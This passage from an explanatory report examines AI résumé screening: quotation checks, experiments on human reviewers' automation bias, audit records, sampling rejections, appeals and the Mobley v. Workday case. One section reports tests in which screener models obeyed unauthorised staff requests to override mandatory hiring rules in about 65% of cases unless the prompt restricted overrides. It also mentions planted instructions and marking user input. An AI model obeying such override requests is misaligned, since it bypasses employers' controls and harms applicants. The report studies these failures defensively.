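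This method makes the new answer fit the explanation, but it doesn't reveal why the model gave its first answer. It could also remove relevant experience from a résumé. If the explanation for rejecting the applicant mentions only testing, the second model might delete her three years of backend work, giving the screener a new reason to reject her. It is probably safer to remove only details that should never count, such as names.

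A test of this kind covers only the factors that someone thinks to change. Even if changing the name, age and college doesn't affect the decision, changing the layout might. Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search finds more factors to test, but it can't find all of them.

### Ask for a quotation for each requirement

An employer can also require the model to quote the part of the résumé that supports each judgment. Simple software can check that the quotation appears in the résumé, and a recruiter can see in seconds whether "wrote SQL queries" shows that the applicant knows SQL. These checks catch skills the model invented. They work less well for rejections, because there is nothing to quote when a skill is missing. To confirm that an applicant has no testing experience, a recruiter has to read the whole résumé.

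The model could quote the SQL line correctly and still base its score on something else, so a correct quotation doesn't show that the line affected the verdict. The employer can know exactly how the checklist led to a rejection only if fixed code calculates the verdict from the ticks. Even then, the employer doesn't know why the model gave each tick.

*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in commercial use that shows recruiters up to eight separate ratings, for criteria such as job title, skills and seniority, instead of a single score, and lets them correct any rating they disagree with. Of the 927 ratings that recruiters confirmed or changed, 888 (95.8%) matched the software's, but for seniority only 72% did. These figures are hard to interpret because recruiters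 saw the software's rating before giving their own, which probably raised agreement, and because they recorded ratings for only 114 of 873 people, perhaps mostly when something looked wrong.

Even this system leaves some rejections unexplained. Before it rates anyone, other software picks about 150 people for each job by comparing embeddings and filtering by location and recency. Anyone who isn't picked gets no ratings.

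### A true reason may be no help to the applicant

It is worth checking every stated reason against the résumé, because this catches invented facts and contradictions. But the check doesn't show the employer why the screener rejected a particular person. Where the law entitles applicants to an explanation, a stated reason that is true of the résumé could therefore still mislead them about why they were rejected.

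In Roy and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the backend résumé slightly higher when it didn't list automated testing. If a screener built on that model included a lack of testing in its feedback to the applicant, she could confirm the gap from her résumé. She might then spend three months learning automated testing, apply again, and get much the same score.

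## What human reviewers catch and miss

Employers who doubt a screener usually have a person check its decisions. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a Resume Builder figure that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. But review protects applicants only if the reviewer notices the screener's mistakes and corrects them.

A human reviewer can fail in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation against one's own evidence or judgment, and it leads reviewers to miss the AI screener's errors. Reviewers with algorithm aversion tend to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment, so they add new errors.

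### Following a racially biased AI

Wilson and colleagues ran the largest experiment so far on how people respond to racially biased hiring advice. They recruited 575 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to do research tasks, and got usable data from 528. For each opening, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two applicants were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. ChatGPT had written these four applicants' work histories, and other participants had rated them about equally strong. The fifth applicant was clearly unqualified. Names and memberships in student and heritage groups signalled race, and all the names were men's.

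The experiment covered 16 occupations. Half, such as nurse practitioner, paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and half, such as housekeeper, paid $30,000 to $35,000. Participants made their first choice without AI. For the next three, they also saw recommendations from a simulated AI, whose racial preferences the researchers had set in advance. The researchers based the moderate preference for white applicants on the behavior of three real embedding models in a separate test.

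Since participants had to pick three people and only four were qualified, a sensible choice always included two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often they picked two white applicants, estimated from 1,526 choices.

| Whom the AI recommended | High-paid jobs | Low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| One applicant from each group | 49% | 54% |
| White applicants about three-quarters of the time | 75% | 70% |
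| White applicants about a quarter of the time | 25% | 23% |
| Only white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, or with a balanced AI, participants showed no clear racial preference (the gap between 41% and 54% could be due to chance). When the AI had a moderate bias, their choices matched it almost exactly. They resisted extreme bias only slightly.

Even participants who followed the AI completely had to pick one non-white applicant, so the 90% figure is not the share of selected applicants who were white. When the AI recommended only white applicants for high-paid jobs, white applicants had about a 95% chance of selection and non-white applicants about 55%. The impact ratio was 0.58, far below the four-fifths threshold.

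Participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them seemed to catch extreme bias when it fitted common stereotypes, such as favouring white applicants for high-paid jobs. Their choices shifted by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 49 points when the bias ran against stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at noticing a familiar bias. The analysis was exploratory and needs repeating, but the result is worrying for employers whose models favour women or Black applicants, as many newer models do in tests.

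The experiment probably overstates how easily an AI can sway a recruiter. The participants were online workers, and many had little or no hiring experience. The researchers dropped the 15% of trials in which participants picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. More importantly, the other four applicants were equally qualified, so a participant who couldn't choose between them could reasonably use the recommendation as a tiebreaker. Each participant also saw each type of bias only once, in a set of five résumés, which is too few to reveal a pattern. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on a bias they have no good way to detect, but not that they would reject a clearly better applicant because of an AI's recommendation.

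### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and others at the European Commission's research centre tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and told them about the bias. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier stage. In the hiring version, they had added up numbers for five minutes, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums.

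One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the last had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The instructions warned that relying on the generic AI might lead to discrimination, and its explanations showed how much each applicant gained or lost for being a man, a woman, a German or an Italian.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and some overrode the fair AI to get the applicant they wanted.

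The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) said in an early summary that the overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which seems to contradict Wilson and colleagues' results. The difference may come from the applicants. These professionals chose between people who differed in education, income and interview score, and they had just written down which traits they preferred, so they had less need for AI advice to break a tie. EU Policy Lab (2025) later concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports that conclusion, though its task, adding up numbers, is very different from most jobs.

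### A better AI and a less careful recruiter

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate screener makes the combined decisions of recruiter and screener more accurate. The study used 181 freelance recruiters with at least a year's experience. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check each decision against a real maths score.

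He randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one that was right about 85% of the time, or a "perfect" one that already had the answers. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was, and they practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

| AI | Recruiter agreed with AI | Recruiter's accuracy | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
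| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 50% more time on each application than those without AI. Those with the 85% accurate AI followed it more often but did no better. This is the evidence for what Dell'Acqua calls "falling asleep at the wheel", when reviewers stop paying attention because the AI is usually right.

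The gap in accuracy between 75.4% and 74.4% could easily be chance. It reaches borderline significance only on a scale that also counts how confident recruiters were. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would hold up in a repeat of the experiment. He also points out that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and the weaker one only "well", so nobody can tell whether the AI's quality or the wording made the difference. The effect on time is much clearer.

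Collins also makes a more uncomfortable point, which is that the 85% AI would have done much better without the recruiters. The averages allow a rough count of what they caught. Out of 100 applications, this AI judged 85 correctly and 15 wrongly. Recruiters disagreed with it on about 26 and got about 74 right, so they must have fixed about 8 of its 15 mistakes while overruling it wrongly about 18 times. (The same sum for the weaker AI has them fixing nearly all of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe, so these counts are only approximate.)

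By this measure, recruiters missed about half of the AI's errors and also overruled it too often, even when it was perfect and they knew it was almost always right. This fits older evidence that managers who overruled a job test tended to make worse hires.

Collins concludes that employers should remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. That makes sense when an AI has been shown to predict accurately what the employer wants to know, as this one had been. Most employers have no such proof for a language model that reads résumés, so they can't tell whether their recruiters worsen or improve its decisions.

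### Where people and AI did better together

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruiting at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job site. For each job, its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact about 23 people. Since 2023, they have also seen a list of 100 people recommended by an AI, which they can use or skip. The AI is a matching model, not a chatbot. The search results don't show recruiters names, photos, ages or genders.

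Kaya, who works at Jobindex, and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). They divided the share of women in the database whom recruiters contacted by the same share for men, so a ratio of 1 means women and men were contacted at equal rates. The ratio would have been 0.699 if Jobindex had automatically contacted the people at the top of the AI's list. It was 0.813 for recruiters who skipped the list and 0.854 for those who used the list and then did their own search.

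Most of the improvement came from people recruiters found in later searches, beyond the AI's recommendations. This group had a ratio of 0.876, compared with 0.791 for the people recruiters picked from the recommendations. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the recommendations improved the later searches, but they couldn't establish how.

Recruiters chose when to use the list, so the jobs in the two groups may differ. The AI's top picks were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters used the list (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), which suggests that the jobs did differ. That difference could explain part of the small gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The rise from 0.710 for the AI's picks to 0.854 for the recruiters' final choices is more convincing because it compares the same jobs.

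Jobindex knows which candidates responded positively when contacted, and more balanced lists did no worse on that measure. But it doesn't know who was hired, and a more equal ratio doesn't prove that recruiters chose better-qualified people.

In the randomised trial by Aka and colleagues, recruiters also chose better applicants with an AI's help, but that AI had interviewed the applicants. In both cases, the AI gave recruiters either new evidence or more names and let them make their own choice. A screener that only scores a résumé the recruiter has no time to read gives her no new evidence and no more names.

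### Why reviewers go along

One reason is anchoring, the influence of a first number or suggestion on later judgments. A recruiter who sees a score of 52 before opening a résumé tends to look for flaws in it. Anchoring can affect even people who distrust the source. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to pick mostly white applicants for high-paid jobs after it recommended only non-white ones.

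Reviewers may also have good reason to save effort. Dell'Acqua's mathematical model assumes that a recruiter reads an application carefully only if the AI leaves enough doubt to make it worthwhile. Suppose a correct decision is worth $1 to her, a careful reading takes 20 cents' worth of time, and careful reading always gives the right answer. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, reading gains her 25 cents on average, so she reads. If it is wrong 15% of the time, reading gains only 15 cents, so she accepts the AI's verdict. She is then right 100% of the time with the weaker AI and 85% of the time with the better one. Real recruiters often make mistakes even when they read carefully, so the actual loss is smaller.

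This calculation leaves out the applicant, who loses far more from a wrongful rejection than the recruiter saves by not reading. Time pressure makes careful reading even harder. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute per qualified applicant to imitate real working conditions, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters took only 20 seconds without AI. At Jobindex, the group of people recruiters contacted was more gender-balanced than the group whose profiles they only glanced at. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to closer attention.

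An AI can also change what the reviewer is looking for. People often work out what they prefer while they are deciding, which psychologists call preference construction. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (2022) links this to the strong influence of recommendations on final choices. In the interviews by Surati and colleagues, some recruiters used AI to draft the job description, interview questions and scoring criteria. One director described a team that used AI-written criteria without checking them. Nobody noticed that the seventh criterion was something the job didn't require, and it distorted the ranking. A recruiter who checks an AI's verdict against criteria like these is comparing one AI's output with another's.

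Those recruiters still felt in control, including the one who advanced an AI agent's picks "almost blindly". The interviews were too few to show how common this is, but they show that a recruiter's feeling of control is poor evidence that she is reviewing the AI's picks.

Some of the recruiters also now treat a résumé that matches the job description perfectly as a warning sign of AI use, and one recruiter is suspicious of words in bold. Several rely more on gut feeling and "culture fit", which can bring back the biases they hoped the AI would remove. An applicant may therefore need polished prose to get past the model, and the recruiter may then hold it against her.

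### The applicants a reviewer never sees

A reviewer who sees only the applicants the screener advanced can't correct a wrongful rejection. The screener in the earlier example advances 200 of 2,400 applicants. The pool has 240 qualified people, and 150 of them are among those 200. A reviewer who judges all 200 résumés correctly will remove the 50 unqualified applicants but will never see the 90 qualified people the screener rejected.

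A fair reviewer who sees only the applicants a screener advances does not correct the screener's bias. If the screener advances 10% of men and 7.5% of equally qualified women, the impact ratio is 0.75. If the reviewer then passes half of each group, 5% of the men and 3.75% of the women remain, and the ratio is still 0.75. She could equalise the rates only by holding the men to a stricter standard than the women, which would be unfair to the men.

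A low rank can have much the same effect as a rejection. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) compares this to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice, in which prejudice stops anyone from seeking or hearing what a person has to say. If an applicant's name lowers her rank, the recruiter may never consider her qualifications.

None of the experiments with simulated recommendations captures this problem, because participants saw every résumé, including those the AI hadn't recommended. Jobindex's recruiters could also search the whole database. A recruiter who works only from a shortlist has less power to correct the AI than the people in any of these studies. Someone has to open the rejected applications, or at least a sample of them, to find the missing 90.

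### What an effective reviewer needs

A human reviewer needs access to the original résumé and the job requirements, as well as the AI's summary and score. Access only helps if reviewers use it. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that hiring managers can read full interview transcripts, but that people very rarely look at them.

A reviewer also needs to be competent enough to disagree with the AI for good reasons. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the benefit of the weaker AI came almost entirely from more experienced recruiters, who were more willing to use their own judgment. The same independence hurt them when the AI was perfect. Heavy use of AI may weaken this competence. One junior recruiter in the interviews was trying to depend less on ChatGPT in case she ever lost access to it. But recruiters can also learn from AI, and one used it to understand the technologies in the jobs she was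 filling.

A reviewer also needs enough time, which is easier to measure. An employer can check its logs to see how long reviewers spend on a résumé before they confirm a rejection. A few seconds is too short for a real review, though a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the screener without being penalized for it. In Gaudeul and colleagues' interviews and workshops, professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. One recruiter interviewed by Surati and colleagues works at a company where every department has a goal of using AI more. If a reviewer's manager counts overrides as lost productivity, or blames her for advancing a bad hire the AI had rejected but not for letting the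 AI reject a good applicant, she has a reason to agree with the AI. None of these experiments varied the penalty for overruling an AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

These conditions make useful review possible but don't guarantee it. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study had the evidence, experience and freedom to disagree, but they still didn't stop the discrimination.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

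The best-supported remedy is to reduce the bias in the screener before anyone reviews its output. Gaudeul and colleagues' fair AI led to less gender bias in the final decisions, while a warning and a visible explanation did not keep the generic AI's bias out of them. In the researchers' own checks, the fair AI was less accurate for hiring, at 85% compared with 91% for the generic AI. Nationality bias persisted, which shows that employers also need to monitor the reviewers.

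Evidence from Jobindex, though not from a randomised trial, supports letting reviewers search beyond the AI's list. This is the only remedy here that can help people the AI left out.

Training people to notice bias has weaker support. Some of Wilson and colleagues' participants took an implicit-association test before they screened résumés. This test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs, such as white faces with high-status words, to detect associations the person may not be aware of. Taking it first shifted choices away from racial stereotypes by up to 13 percentage points, which was the increase in preference for Black applicants over white ones for high-paid jobs. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices, so a simple reminder about stereotypes might work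 just as well. The researchers also didn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the AI, which is the effect reviewers need when the AI is biased.

Dell'Acqua suggests designing AI to keep people engaged, even if that makes it less accurate. By his own figures, this would be a bad choice for an employer that has the 85% accurate AI, because recruiters using the weaker AI were only 75% accurate. He also suggests stronger incentives for accuracy, which seems more promising, but he didn't test this.

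Recruiters could also judge each résumé before they see the AI's verdict. Surati and colleagues similarly recommend that recruiters explain their reasoning before they see the AI's output. Judging first should prevent anchoring, at least in the first judgment, but none of these studies tested it in hiring. It adds little work for applications that a person will read anyway, such as those just below the cutoff, since the software only has to hide the score until the recruiter records a decision. Doing it for all 2,400 applicants would use up the time the screener was meant to save.

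A recruiter who records her decision before seeing the AI's score might still change her mind once she sees it. But the employer would have both decisions on record, so it could count how often she switches to match the score and have a second recruiter, who hasn't seen the score, judge whether those switches were improvements.

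## Permissions, records, spot checks and appeals

If an AI screener advances 200 of 2,400 applicants and a recruiter reads only those 200 applications, she can take responsibility for those, but someone else has to be responsible for the other 2,200.

Roy and colleagues propose a division of labour that makes this possible. The model judges only which qualifications the résumé gives evidence for. Written rules, which ordinary code can apply, turn those judgments into an outcome. Only designated people can change a rule or grant an exception.

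The backend applicant misses the checklist's 80% cutoff because the model finds no evidence of automated testing. The manager who set the weights and the cutoff is responsible for that result, although he never saw her résumé. If the model overlooked a line about testing, the person who approved the model for use is responsible for the error. If the head of HR waives the testing requirement, she is responsible for the waiver. A model that returns only "reject" combines all of these choices in one output, and nobody at the employer can explain them.

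The names in the records also have to be accurate. For its 2026 report *Recruitment rewired*, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers who had volunteered. The chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager whose software labels applicants green, amber or red. He only glances at the red ones before rejecting them, and the ICO treats those rejections as fully automated. Records that list him as the person who decided are misleading. It would be more accurate to record that a rule rejected the applicant, and who owns the rule. The employer would then know whom to ask, although the rejection would still be automated, since the ICO doesn't count designing or configuring a tool as involvement in a particular decision.

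### When staff ask the model for a favour

Some screening tools let staff type requests to the model, so a recruiter could ask it to advance a friend. Roy and colleagues tested this with 56 résumés, half of which lacked three required qualifications. A user without permission to make exceptions told the model to drop a mandatory requirement and shortlist the applicant. The table shows how often the four models followed this instruction.

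| What the prompt contained | Unauthorised requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| The hiring rule only | About 65% |
| The rule, and a ban on anyone overriding it | About 6% |
| The rule, and which users may override it | About 6% |
| Either of the last two, with the user's request marked | Lower still, down to about 1% |

Marking here means replacing every space in the request with a symbol, as in the tests with planted instructions.

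A total ban doesn't suit an employer that sometimes has good reason to make an exception, so the researchers also tested requests from authorised users. With both a permission list and marking, three of the four models obeyed every authorised request. They rarely obeyed a user who merely claimed to be the policy administrator, and GPT-OSS-120B never did.

These results are good for a prompt but not good enough for access control. The tests used fixed requests, while a determined recruiter can reword hers and try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, she would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts. At 1%, she would need 69 attempts for the same chance. The remaining model also failed to obey some authorised requests, so a legitimate exception might not be applied.

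A prompt can only state who has permission, and the model may not enforce it. The application around the model can check who has logged in and block an action outright, so Roy and colleagues leave both jobs to the application. It is probably simplest to keep the model out of exceptions altogether. The head of HR's account, but not the recruiter's, has a button for waiving a requirement, and code applies the waiver. The recruiter can still ask the model to explain a verdict, but the model's reply can't change the applicant's status.

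The employer also has to restrict other ways of getting the same result. A recruiter who can lower the weight for testing from 2 points to 1 doesn't need an exception to pass the backend applicant. The same goes for anyone who can edit the prompt, move the cutoff or send commands through a connected program. The ICO's *Fairness, bias and discrimination* reports that some employers in its study had limited what hiring managers could see and switched off functions they didn't need.

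However, having permission to make an exception doesn't make the exception fair. Roy and colleagues point out that a system can correctly obey an administrator's improper request. Someone other than the administrator should therefore review the exceptions from time to time.

### What to keep on record

In draft guidance, the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), the regulator recommends a system that can produce an audit trail of the main points behind each decision. For a résumé screener, a reviewer would need:

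- the original file and the text the model received, since the parser may have lost a line;
- the versions of the model and prompt, and the weights and cutoff in force that day;
- the verdict, and the passage the model relied on for each requirement;
- any exception, who granted it and why;
- who made the final decision or, if nobody read the application, which rule decided and who owns it;
- any later review or appeal, and its result.

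An employer may be unable to supply the model version if its vendor switches models without telling customers, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes.

Exceptions need their own entry because a waived requirement is easily mistaken for one the applicant met. If the head of HR waives testing for the backend applicant, the code can leave testing out of the total, which gives her 7 of 7 points. If the software marks testing as met instead, she gets 9 of 9. She advances either way, but the second record is false. Her new manager may rely on it and put her in charge of testing. An auditor comparing the model's ticks with the résumé will blame the model for a mistake it didn't make. If 30 other applicants failed only because they lacked testing, nobody will notice that she got a waiver and they didn't.

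Roy and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether records like these help reviewers catch mistakes. More official detail may follow in a statutory code. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the ICO was collecting evidence for the code until 20 November 2026, including evidence on how companies log AI agents' actions.

### Reading a random sample of the rejections

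By reading some of the 2,200 rejected applications at random, the employer can get an idea of whether its screener missed 10 qualified people or 90. If a share p of the rejections are wrong, the chance that n checks turn up at least one is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When 2% are wrong, 150 checks give 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. At three minutes each, they take seven and a half hours.

| Qualified people among the 2,200 rejected | Average number in a sample of 150 | Chance of finding at least one |
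|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.5%) | 0.7 | 50% |
| 44 (2%) | 3 | 95% |
| 90 (4%) | 6 | 99.8% |

A screener with a 2% error rate can still miss almost a quarter of qualified applicants, for example if it advances 150 of them and rejects 44.

The sample gives only a rough estimate of the total. If the reviewer finds three wrongful rejections in 150, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 5.7%, or 9 to 126 people. If she finds none, it could still be as high as 2%. Applicants wrongly rejected outside the sample stay rejected unless the employer looks for the cause. If the parser dropped the skills column from one résumé, for instance, the employer can search for every file with that layout and screen those applicants again.

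If the reviewer recognises only half of the qualified applicants she reviews, the chance of finding at least one of the 44 falls from 95% to 78%. She should read the applications without seeing their scores, and the employer can mix in some that passed so that she doesn't expect them all to be weak.

Some problems need a different test. A sample of 150 might include only a dozen applicants over 50, far too few to show whether the screener treats them worse. The sample also can't show who would have done the job well, because the employer hired none of them. It has to include people who failed a knockout question, people whose files the software couldn't read, and people ranked so low that nobody opened their applications. Reviewers who read only the applications just below the cutoff will probably find more mistakes per hour, but they will learn little about the rest.

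The ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026) recommends checking a sample of automated decisions by hand, but doesn't specify how many. In one of the ICO's case studies, there was no evidence that the employer periodically reviewed its tool's decisions, and the employer didn't track how often recruiters offered jobs to applicants the tool had marked red.

### Testing before release and after every change

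Spot checks find mistakes after they have affected applicants, so an employer should test the screener before using it. The test should use the exact prompt and rules planned for real screening, and include résumés with known gaps, copies with different names, repeated runs, planted instructions and unauthorised requests. Roy and colleagues recommend a small pilot for each kind of job, because the same model can weight requirements very differently for different jobs.

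The employer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. When the ICO audited companies that sell recruitment AI, one hadn't formally measured its tool's accuracy and thought "at least better than random" was good enough. According to *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, the ICO replied that this usually isn't enough when the AI makes decisions by itself, and that a tool should reach its target accuracy before it processes anyone's data.

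A pass applies only to the configuration the employer tested, so a new model, prompt, decision interface, rule or set of permissions calls for a retest. The employer should run the old and new versions on the same saved applications and count the individual verdicts that change. It should also run the old version twice to see how many verdicts change by chance. If 4 change between the two old runs and 30 change with the update, a person should read those 30 résumés before the new version goes live. Employers should save the old verdicts, because a vendor may withdraw the old model before anyone can rerun it.

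An employer also needs to decide in advance when to stop. Suppose it tolerates a 2% rate of wrongful rejections and suspends automatic rejection whenever a sample of 150 contains five or more. A screener exactly at the 2% limit would trigger a needless stop about 18% of the time, while one that had wrongly rejected 90 people would trigger a stop about 74% of the time. A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more failures. Some reasons to stop, such as an unannounced model change or a sudden jump in unreadable files, don't require statistics. During a stop, the employer should hold rejection emails while a person investigates. It should also name who can order a stop and who can lift it. The ICO suggests corrective actions such as changing the threshold, updating the model and adding human oversight.

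Many employers that spoke to the ICO said they already ask developers about bias tests, run trials and monitor their tools, in some cases with monthly bias reviews. The ICO's report was not an audit and did not examine what happened to applicants.

### Appeals that can change the result

Random checks are a poor way to find rare mistakes. The ICO's draft guide, *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, describes an employer that receives 20,000 applications and uses software that is 99.9% accurate. The ICO expects the software to eliminate about 20 suitable people. A random sample of 150 rejections would have only about a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and the employer would have to read nearly 3,000 rejections for a 95% chance.

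Applicants can do better because they know their own qualifications. In the ICO's example, the employer explains that the software removes only people who don't meet the stated criteria, so anyone who does meet them can challenge the rejection. This works well with a checklist, because the backend applicant can point to her line about testing if the parser lost it. But if she scored 69 against a cutoff of 70 because her résumé was in paragraphs, she can't tell what to challenge.

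An appeal also has to reach someone who can reverse the decision. The ICO's draft guidance calls for a trained reviewer who has that authority, sees the original data and considers anything new the applicant sends. Running the screener again isn't a substitute, since it may well repeat the mistake. In the ICO's view, spot checks aren't a substitute either, because the applicant has no say in whether her case is checked. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that Britain's legal right to this kind of review doesn't cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced them. But an employer can offer the same appeal to everyone, so that it doesn't have to argue about whether a manager's involvement was meaningful.

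Such appeals seem to be uncommon in practice. The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* reports that two employers offered human review of a decision, although *Key findings*, from the same report, says "many" had standard procedures for contesting one. One employer used a chatbot to interview applicants and decide whom to meet. The employer told applicants by email that they could ask for human review, but it had no process for handling the requests.

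Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected applicants rarely query a decision. The ICO couldn't explain why. The low number of queries doesn't show that the decisions were right, because people can't easily contest a decision if they don't know that software made it, what it was based on or where to write. However, the law firm DLA Piper reports in *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026) that applicants increasingly exercise their data rights, often with requests written by AI. The firm sells help with handling such requests.

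The ICO's draft guidance generally allows a month for a response, but its recruitment guide adds that an employer must correct a mistake quickly enough for the applicant to still be considered for the job. If interviews start two weeks after the rejections go out, a successful appeal on day 30 may come too late for the applicant to get an interview. The employer could allow a week for appeals before it fills the interview list, or keep a few interview places open.

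The employer should count how many appeals succeed, because frequent reversals suggest a fault in the screener. This count can't be used to calculate the screener's error rate, since the people who appeal aren't a random sample. When an appeal exposes a fault that affected other applicants, such as a failure to read the skills column of a résumé, the employer should reopen all the affected applications, even if those applicants never complained.

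There is little published evidence on what these measures cost. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, lists fairness testing, record keeping and handling requests among the continuing costs for organisations that automate decisions, but the only compliance cost it estimates is £111 per organisation for reading the guidance. Staff time gives a rough idea. If 44 of the 2,200 rejected applicants appeal and each review takes 15 minutes, the total is 11 hours. If AI makes appealing so easy that 220 people do it, the reviews take 55 hours, more than the 40 hours needed to read all 2,400 applications for a minute each. The employer could cut the 55 hours to about 11 by asking each applicant who appeals to name the requirement she meets and the line in her résumé that shows it, if a reviewer can then check the claim in three minutes.

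## Lawsuits over who is responsible for a rejection

If a vendor's AI rejects an applicant and her appeal to the employer fails, she can sue the employer, the vendor, or both. American courts have only begun to decide when a vendor is liable, mostly in one case, *Mobley v. Workday*, which has not reached trial.

### Discrimination with and without intent

American law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as race, age or disability. Disparate impact means using a selection method that looks neutral but disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended. Suppose a screener marks down applicants with a gap of more than a year in their work history. If the employer chose that rule to keep out people who had been ill, it is disparate treatment. Even if the employer only wanted recent experience,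 the rule could still have a disparate impact on disabled applicants.

The case against iTutorGroup, which hired people to teach English online, is a simple example of alleged disparate treatment. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, sued in 2022. It alleged that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and had turned away more than 200 qualified Americans this way. The company rejected one woman who applied with her real date of birth, then offered her an interview when she applied again with a more recent date of birth. iTutorGroup settled for $365,000 in 2023 and denied wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the allegations.

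A rule like that needs no AI, and anyone who reads the code can see what it does. It was also the employer's own rule, so there was little doubt about whom to sue. When a vendor's model grades résumés for hundreds of employers, reading the code doesn't show how it grades them, and it is less clear whom to sue.

### Can a vendor that hires nobody be liable?

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software since 2017 without getting any of them. He did not sue the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 for lack of detail but let him file another, according to Clearinghouse's case file, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

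The federal laws Mobley relies on apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In April 2024, the EEOC sided with Mobley, telling the court that he had alleged enough for Workday to count as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of employers, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024).

Rita Lin, the federal judge hearing the case in San Francisco, let it go ahead on the agent theory in July 2024. Lin (2024) explained in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* that anti-discrimination laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. If an employer hands over a traditional part of its job, such as rejecting applicants, whoever takes it on can be liable too, whether they use software or a person to read résumés. Treating the two differently, she wrote, would "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern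 era".

Lin also asked Workday's lawyers about a hypothetical vendor whose tool, as the vendor knows but the employers don't, screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyers accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that without agent liability, it seemed nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

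Under this theory, if an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and drops everyone over 40, the company that makes the spreadsheet program is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. The same is probably true of a vendor whose software applies a knockout question written by the employer. A vendor whose model reads a résumé and decides how well the applicant fits the job is much closer to being an agent. Lin's ruling doesn't settle the many cases in between, such as a checklist where a model proposes the weights and the employer accepts them without reading them.

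Lin rejected the employment-agency theory because such agencies find workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She did not rule on the indirect-employer theory. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because, even if Workday knew that its tools had discriminatory effects, that would not mean it intended them. Mobley can ask to bring those claims back if Workday's documents show intent.

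### How much a hundred rejections prove

At that stage, Lin had to assume that Mobley's factual allegations were true and ask only whether they made a plausible case. She found that they did, partly because so many employers had rejected him. One had turned him down for a job much like the one he was already doing there as a contractor. Another rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

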